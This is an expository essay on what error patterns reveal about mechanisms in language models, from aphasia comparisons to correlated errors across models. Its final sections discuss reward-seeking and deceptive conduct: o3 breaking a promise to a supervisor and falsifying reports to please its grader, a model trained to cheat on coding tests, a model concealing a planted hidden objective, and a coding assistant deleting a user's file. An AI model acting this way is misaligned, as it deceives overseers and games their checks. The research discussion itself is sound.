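In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, a follow-up to the July study, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared errors on individual pictures instead of error profiles. This time they also reasoned from something the model lacks. On the standard account, a person naming a picture first chooses a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA has to choose a word, but it outputs written tokens and has no purpose-built stage for assembling sounds. If the two stages are separate in people, a damaged LLaVA should make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients do, but it should not match them on errors that arise while assembling sounds.

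The researchers had 88 patients' responses to the 175 pictures and about 37 million responses from damaged versions of LLaVA. For each picture, they calculated how often the patients and the damaged models made a given kind of error. They used these to calculate the rank correlation between the two rates across pictures, which is 1 if both rates rank the pictures in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

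| Response | Example for "cat" | Did they predict a match? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | Yes | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "table" | Yes | 0.44 |
| No response | (silence) | Left open | 0.42 |
| Mixed error | "rat" | Yes | 0.41 |
| Nonword with similar sounds | "cag" | Left open | 0.35 |
| Semantic error | "dog" | Yes | 0.32 |
| Formal error | "mat" | No | 0.110 |
| Neologism | "blorf" | No | 0.084 |

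The last two correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero, so all six definite predictions were right. Some were less risky than others. The July study had used the same model and test and had already found that the model made too few formal errors, so the researchers had good reason to expect trouble with them. The item-by-item result is still new, because the July study counted errors without comparing them picture by picture.

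The nonwords are harder to explain. On the standard account they also arise while people assemble sounds, yet here the damaged models matched people with aphasia on them. After seeing this result, Yang and colleagues explain the match by saying that pictures with weak or ambiguous meanings lead to nonwords whatever happens in the second stage. They had left the prediction for nonwords open, so the result could not have counted against them.

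### Could rare or badly scored errors explain the gap?

Rarity doesn't explain the low correlation for formal errors. Rare errors can correlate poorly because their rates are mostly noise, but Yang and colleagues report that formal errors made up 6.3% of responses, compared with 2.7% for semantic errors and 1.5% for mixed errors, both of which matched.

Noise can come from other sources, such as a few patients who produce most of the errors of one kind. If $R$ is the reliability of each set of rates, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none, then roughly

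$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{model}} \times R_{\text{patients}}}$$

The model's reliability is above 0.998 in every category because the researchers repeated the test so many times. If the true correlation for formal errors were 0.40, similar to the categories that matched, the patients' reliability would have to be about $(0.110/0.40)^2 \approx 0.08$ to produce a correlation of 0.110. Over 90% of the variation between pictures would then be noise, which seems unlikely with more than 900 patient responses to each picture. But Yang and colleagues give reliability only for the model. They could measure the patients' reliability by splitting the patients into two groups and checking whether the same pictures cause formal errors in both.

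Poor scoring is not an obvious explanation either. The researchers' automatic classifier scored 0.83 for both formal errors and neologisms, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experts. It scored lower on the nonwords, at 0.78, yet those matched. Adding 15% random mistakes to the model's labels left the pattern unchanged. Consistent scoring mistakes would be harder to rule out. The July study, which used the same kind of classifier, treated two words as similar in sound if they shared, for example, a first or last sound. By that standard, many randomly chosen words would count as formal errors. If most of LLaVA's formal errors arose this way, they would have little in common with a patient saying "mat" for "cat".

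The gap between the correlations for semantic and formal errors is also less clear than it looks, because one correlation can be significant and another not even when the two are similar. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for semantic errors and from −0.04 to 0.26 for formal errors. When the researchers analyzed damage to each layer separately, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27 at layer 19, although the highest correlation among 40 layers will be high partly by chance.

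### Do the matches reflect the same mechanism?

Differences in how hard the pictures are could explain the six matches without any stages. Some pictures, such as the stethoscope and the microscope, are hard for both patients and the model, perhaps because their names are uncommon. Both will make more errors of most kinds on a hard picture, so their rates of those errors will correlate even if the causes differ. Formal errors may be an exception because they require a similar-sounding word to say by mistake. Short, familiar words like "cat" have many similar-sounding words, while "stethoscope" has hardly any. Word frequency alone might therefore match patients' error rates in the same six categories but not for formal errors.

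The errors on individual pictures fit this explanation. On 117 of the 175 pictures, the most common failure for both patients and the model was to give no response. On the other 58, their most common kinds of error always differed. For the stethoscope, patients mostly produced nonwords, while the model mostly produced semantic errors. To test whether patients and the model share a mechanism or only fail on the same pictures, the researchers could check whether the model's semantic errors predict patients' semantic errors better than they predict patients' nonwords.

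Yang and colleagues also argue that patients with severe aphasia were hardest to match because most of their errors involve sounds. But they report a correlation of −0.75 between how well a patient could be matched and a score on which higher numbers mean milder aphasia. This means that milder patients were harder to match, the opposite of what they claim.

When the researchers ran the same LLaVA model through a second program, it matched patients on only one or two categories instead of six. Four smaller models tested with that program did no better, and three of them gave unrelated words about two-thirds of the time or more. The two programs also combined the results in different ways, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. The six matches could depend on details of how the researchers added the damage.

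A stage that nobody built may still develop during training. Language models learn how words are spelled although they receive only tokens, and they could learn something about pronunciation from rhymes and misspellings. The July study reported that damaged versions of LLaVA often produced nonwords that sounded like the target, and attributed the shortage of formal errors to trouble finding a real word by its sound. Researchers could train probes to test whether LLaVA represents the sounds of words. Yang and colleagues propose a more direct test, adding a component trained on speech sounds. If the missing stage explains the shortage, the larger model should begin to make formal errors on the same pictures where patients make them.

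## Mistakes shared between systems

Damaged versions of LLaVA failed on many of the same pictures as people with aphasia, perhaps only because those pictures are hard to name. In general, two systems that make the same mistakes may work in the same way, or they may work differently and have trouble with the same items. Some overlap will also occur by chance, so researchers first need to measure how much the overlap exceeds chance.

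### Agreement beyond chance

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two systems are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors are independent, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong should be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

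If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which they actually agree, kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two systems that are each right on 90% of items will, by chance, both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Each system then shares half of its errors with the other, compared with a tenth by chance.

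Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare people with networks that recognise objects in images. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people had an average kappa of 0.33 with each other but 0.07 with ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, agreed with people no more closely. Yet the two networks had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. The low agreement with people is evidence that the networks recognised objects differently from people. The networks' agreement with each other is harder to interpret, because both had learned from the same photographs.

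*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) later added confidence intervals to results for 52 image networks. The gap between people and networks remained, but the ranking of the networks was no longer reliable because each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Even with 400 images, an interval can span about 0.2.

Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. Suppose one system is right on 90% of items and another on 60%, and the weaker one fails every item the stronger one fails. They agree on 70% of items and would agree on 58% by chance, so kappa is 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. Their errors overlap as much as these accuracies allow, yet the low kappa looks like a sign of different mechanisms. Klein and colleagues recommend tests with at least 1,000 items and accuracy around 75%.

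### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can check how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

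Models matched more often when they came from the same company or were built on the same base design. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend. They adapted kappa to use the probability that each model gives to every option. If two models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, their observed agreement on a question is

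$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections.

Greater confidence can raise this measure even if the models do not become more alike. Suppose two identical models each give the right option a 50% chance on every question and split the rest evenly among the wrong options. Their similarity is 0. If both are certain of the right answer on half the questions and certain of the same wrong answer on each of the others, their similarity is 1. But Kim and colleagues found the trend using only the answers the models chose, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

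Newer models share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model agreed with the reference answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among five weaker open models, the average correlation was only 0.20.

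### Why stronger models might err together

Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so the models may learn the same misconceptions. Their designs are also similar. Goel and colleagues tried to separate these causes using a version of the Falcon model with the Mamba design, which has no attention heads. After both versions had been tuned to follow instructions, the Mamba version had a similarity of 0.11 with standard Falcon and 0.07 with Meta's Llama 3.1. Goel and colleagues suggest that design may matter less than training data. But standard Falcon had a similarity of 0.17 with Llama, so changing the design seems to have cut that similarity by more than half. The comparison includes too few models to establish either conclusion.

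A tempting wrong option could make very different models match. Suppose that each question has one wrong option that attracts a failing model 75% of the time, while the other two attract it 12.5% of the time each. Two failing models that choose independently will then match with probability

$$0.75^2 + 2 \times 0.125^2 \approx 0.59$$

This is almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options are closer to being right, and that better models may prefer them. Matches would then rise with accuracy simply because better models rule out the implausible options.

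Questions without answer options avoid this problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough numerical estimates. All the models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This trend is weak evidence about mechanism, because people show it too, and so would any estimator that moved its guesses towards typical values. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the trend, the models' errors on individual questions were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

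Mistakes in the answer key also create shared errors, because models that answer correctly are all marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in one large test that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same option out of the nine marked wrong. Either a faulty key or a tempting wrong option would easily explain that.

A faulty key affects strong models more than weak ones. Suppose that a share $\epsilon$ of the reference answers is wrong, and that two judges independently identify the better response with probability $a$. Both will appear to be wrong on a share of items equal to

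$$\epsilon a^2 + (1-\epsilon)(1-a)^2$$

If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, judges who are really right 96% of the time will appear to be right 92% of the time, about the same as the three models that Hossain and colleagues tested. The judges' apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, even if they make their real mistakes independently. For judges who are really right 65% of the time, the correlation will be only about 0.02. A few wrong reference answers could therefore explain much of the difference in error correlation between strong and weak models.

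Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this check for the weaker models, where the calculation predicts little effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič have better evidence against faulty answer keys as an explanation, at least for their own test. They flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the average error across models by only 5.3%.

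Events determine the answers to forecasting questions, so there is no answer key that could be wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If two forecasters both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads on every flip, their errors are perfectly correlated.

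The way researchers run a test can also link errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that one model's errors on different questions became linked when every question in a run shared a random seed or worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Rotating the options exposed the preference, because it stayed with the letters when the answers moved.

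### Do models make human mistakes?

People differ from one another, so nobody should expect a model to match them perfectly. *CogGym* (2026) compared new participants' responses in 15 psychology experiments with those of the original participants. The squared correlation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.62 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the original participants. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments.

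In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. In one, some soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models often got this wrong. Small changes had large effects. When the item was coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. Across types of question, people's accuracy correlated with Gemma 4 12B's answers at 0.89.

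Studdiford and Lupyan then identified attention heads in the models that responded to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain, and others that responded to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Removing the content heads reduced the match with people more than removing the relation heads or random heads did. It also reduced accuracy more, so general damage may explain part of the effect.

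The paper concludes that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. The intervention supports this for the models, but the evidence for people is still only behavioural. The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people, and both models avoided many of the mistakes people made.

A model can also learn to reproduce people's choices directly. Binz and colleagues further trained a language model on data from psychology experiments and described the result, Centaur, in *Nature* in July 2025. Centaur predicted people's choices in 160 experiments, and its predictions extended to new participants and unfamiliar tasks. These results are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a model can learn what people tend to choose without following the steps they take to choose it.

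Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* describes a test of Centaur by Liu and Ding, who replaced the task descriptions with the instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur still chose the correct answers to the original questions. It must have got them from the rest of the prompt or from patterns learned in training, so its accurate predictions do not show that it performs the tasks as people do.

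The test gives less evidence about how Centaur uses normal instructions, because its training may not have included an instruction as unusual as the one tested. A more relevant test would reverse an ordinary instruction, for example by asking for the smaller reward instead of the larger, and check whether Centaur's choices reversed as people's would.

### What a correct answer proves

If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, even their correct answers need to be interpreted differently. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus.

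Let $f$ be one interpretation of a concept, $f^*$ the correct one, and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people can have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is the smallest set for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A model's interpretation of a concept may lie outside $F_h$, so the model could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

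One study tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time to produce or edit an example of it, and they misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

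The argument about exams is sound, but these failures count as potemkins only if people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Rhyming also requires information about sounds, which tokens don't directly provide, so GPT-4o may have understood the rhyme scheme but failed to find a suitable word.

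### When different errors count for more

Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard sorting programs, use different methods but always produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. But if two programs consistently gave different outputs for the same list, they would have to differ in some way. Different errors are therefore usually stronger evidence against a shared mechanism than shared errors are for one.

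Shared errors can still be strong evidence of a common origin when there are many and they match almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of about 3,000 questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Tempting wrong options could hardly produce such a close match, so the models, or the recorded answers, probably share a source.

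Systems that share a mechanism can still make different errors if those errors are random slips. If a model has a 10% chance of slipping on each item, its errors on two runs will have a kappa of about 0. Random differences in training can also make errors differ. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. That is lower than the correlation for GPT, Claude and Grok, which come from three different companies.

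Even repeatable differences between two systems' errors may come from outside the mechanism under study. Two people can multiply by the same method and get different answers because one of them misremembers 7 × 8. Before treating their different errors as evidence against a shared method, a researcher would have to check that both people know their times tables and that each makes the same errors again on the same problems.

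## Errors as evidence about goals

A wrong goal, a false belief and a lapse can all lead a model to make the same error. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a file that its user wanted to keep. Its goal may have been to make the tests pass, and the file contained a test that kept failing. It may have had the right goal but mistaken the file for a temporary copy. Or it may have lost track of the user's instructions during a long session.

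Goals are harder to infer from errors than representations are. If a model stores numbers as separate digits, certain wrong sums follow fairly directly. But a goal leads to particular actions only in combination with what the system believes and how well it plans, so a researcher can explain an unwanted action by changing their assumptions about any of the three. In September 2026, Anthropic had to separate mistaken beliefs from wrong aims when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems.

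### One set of actions, several goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching everything the person does. Their argument uses only behaviour, so it applies to AI systems too. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into actions and contains all of the agent's flaws. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$, which gives the agent's action in every situation.

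Imagine an assistant that books the cheaper of two flights, except that it chooses an airline called Northair whenever Northair costs less than £20 more. At least three combinations of goal and flaw produce exactly these bookings:

| | Goal | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pay as little as possible | Reads every Northair price as £20 too low |
| B | Pay little, but treat flying with Northair as worth £20 | None |
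| C | Pay as much as possible | Reads every Northair price as £20 too low, and always picks the option it ranks last |

Watching more bookings won't help, because the three assistants agree on every pair of flights. Assistant C is an example of a general construction. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

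Any behaviour that fits a goal also fits the opposite goal, pursued by an agent that gets everything backwards, because the two reversals cancel. The translations in Anderson's argument about mental images cancel in much the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not reliably identify its goal. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the opposite goal is almost as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, such as one in which the agent plans perfectly and its only goal is to do exactly what it does. They argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person is longer because it has to describe every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects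 what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account is very short. They exclude such contrived languages, although nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone. A common assumption in research is that an agent chooses better actions more often and that its mistakes are random:

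$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. This rules out assistant C, which reliably chooses the worst option. But it also favours B over A, because misreading every Northair price is a systematic flaw and not a random one. If A is the true explanation, an observer who makes this assumption will wrongly conclude that the assistant likes Northair.

Changing the situation can separate A from B. If the assistant receives the prices in a form it reads correctly, it should stop favouring Northair under A but not under B. This test also assumes that the misreading doesn't carry over to the new format, which a sceptic could dispute. With an open model, a researcher could also probe how the model represents the prices internally. Finding that it stores a £110 Northair fare as £90 would be good evidence for A.

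### Do inconsistent errors rule out a goal?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, relied on a different assumption. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal should keep producing the same wrong outcome, while a model that is just muddled should produce different ones. So they gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

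Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions $i$:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the same kind of list for the option the model chose, and $\bar f$ the average of $f$ over many attempts. One version of the measure, based on the Brier score, is

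$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f \rVert^2}_{\text{Error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y - \bar f \rVert^2}_{\text{Bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f - f \rVert^2}_{\text{Variance}}$$

The table applies this to four invented models answering a question with options A to D, where A is right.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
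| Torn | A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Scattered | A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Nearly reliable | A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Each wrong answer has an error of 2 and each right answer has an error of 0, so the scattered model's average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which differs from (1, 0, 0, 0) by a squared distance of 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. The remaining 0.72 is variance. The torn model is right just as often, but its errors are less incoherent because its wrong answers are all B.

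Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each task about 30 times. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. Their main results for multiple choice use a version of the measure based on log probabilities, but the Brier version showed the same trends.

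Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more incoherent in attempts longer than the model's median for that question than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the questions could explain it, because there may be short plausible arguments for only one or two of the answer options, while longer arguments could support more of them. Uncertainty might also make a model reason for longer and change its answer more often. In the hot mess paper itself, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave models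 a larger reasoning budget, which makes length an unlikely cause.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose slightly with size, but the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. In their later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the link between incoherence and reasoning length their most robust finding and the effect of size inconsistent.

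Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, though it still treats badly chosen training goals as a concern. The LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. RobertM added that the smaller networks in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, which is different from having a wrong goal. Error-incoherence is also a share of the total error, so it can be close to 100% even when the total is tiny.

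In the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one author agreed that "incoherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In another reply, the research team apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. They argued that a model with almost no bias would be safer even if its errors were nearly all variance, because any unwanted goal would vary from run to run.

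The nearly reliable model in the table is a counterexample. All of its errors are the same, yet its error-incoherence is 90%. In general, if a model goes wrong with probability $e$ and always chooses the same wrong option, its squared bias is $2e^2$ and its total error is $2e$, so

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{2e - 2e^2}{2e} = 1 - e$$

A model that sabotaged a task on one attempt in a hundred, in the same way and for the same reason each time, would have an error-incoherence of 99%. The measure combines how often a model fails with how similar its failures are. Researchers could measure the similarity separately by looking only at the failed attempts and counting how often two of them have the same outcome.

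A consistent goal could produce varied errors in other ways too. Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples in their GPQA and MMLU prompts. A model that always failed with one set and never with the others would seem inconsistent, even though its behaviour would be predictable. An agent might also vary its errors on purpose. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (2019) that many people who fake a disability deliberately answer at random.

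Consistent errors don't require a goal either. BERT repeatedly failed on the same kinds of sentence because it relied on a shortcut, and a broken program that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of zero.

Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes intervening to find the causes. If repeating a crucial instruction just before the harmful action prevents it, the model had probably lost track of the instruction. If the model behaves well once it has an explicit way to ask for more information, it probably lacked information. A failure that persists after both changes is more likely to reflect what the model values. The post predicts that few failures would persist, but it reports no experiment. The reminder is also an imperfect test, because it could change the behaviour of a model with a wrong goal by suggesting that someone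 is watching.

### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how changing the situation can distinguish between two goals. The game's character runs through a level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

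The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels where it died or got stuck separately, as failures of ability. They use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for failures in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

Counting coins would have been a misleading way to tell whether the agent was looking for them, because an agent can pick up a coin that is simply on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the levels with a randomly placed coin, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards.

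*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that fairly small changes to the training levels prevented the problem. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. This suggests that the first agent went to the end because nothing in its training had distinguished that goal from getting the coin. The result doesn't fully rule out a false belief, since an agent might seek coins but fail to recognise one in the middle of a level. A probe could check whether the agent's internal state registers the coin as it runs past.

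### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers of language models face a similar ambiguity. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what they intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. They also couldn't rely on the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced its choice. Instead they did the following:

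1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The documents never describe how AI models respond, so a model can't just imitate them.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents.
3. They trained another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

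If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model shows behaviour $f$ after learning that the grader wants it and the developers don't, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developers'. Højmark and colleagues included both parties because early experiments with only one were ambiguous. A model that read about one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it, so it might follow the grader's preference to please the developers.

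The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
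|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when this meant being honest against its developers' supposed wishes. A fixed goal of finishing tasks would have led it to break the promise in both conditions, and a fixed commitment to honesty would have led it to keep the promise in both. Random lapses can't explain the result, because they would not depend on which documents the model had read. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same contrast between the early and late versions.

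Højmark and colleagues also used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions just learned more from the documents, since that should have strengthened their other preferences too. Even if the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, that alone would not explain why the effect grew.

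To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. But the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four task sets, perhaps because the original model already did. A change in the measure during training is therefore easier to interpret than a single value.

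They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods it had learned, so the training seems to have made it respond more to graders in general. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

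The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The two models would behave the same way while a grader was present, but might behave very differently without one.

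### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can plant a goal in a model and then check whether others can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Reward models are graders that learn from human judgements. The researchers had taught the model about flaws in these graders, most of them invented. For example, the model learned that they give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is good evidence that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

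Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Because only one team worked this way, the comparison is weak evidence about how much behaviour alone can reveal. The task was hard because chocolate in a recipe looks like a harmless quirk, and an investigator would have no reason to link it to reward models without already suspecting a connection.

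Behaviour could still reveal a good deal when researchers used unusual prompts. The model had learned to conceal its goal when answering as the assistant, but it disclosed information it otherwise withheld when Marks and colleagues had it write the user's side of a conversation.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

In one situation, errors alone can prove that someone knows the right answers. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, which psychologists use on people who may be faking memory loss. The person looks at 50 line drawings and then sees each one again beside a new drawing and has to choose the familiar one. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right. The probability that a guesser gets 15 or fewer right is

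$$P(X \le 15) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{50}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 0.003$$

A person who scores 15 has almost certainly recognised many of the drawings and chosen the other one. The number of people tested matters, because we would expect about one in 300 people who were guessing to score this low.

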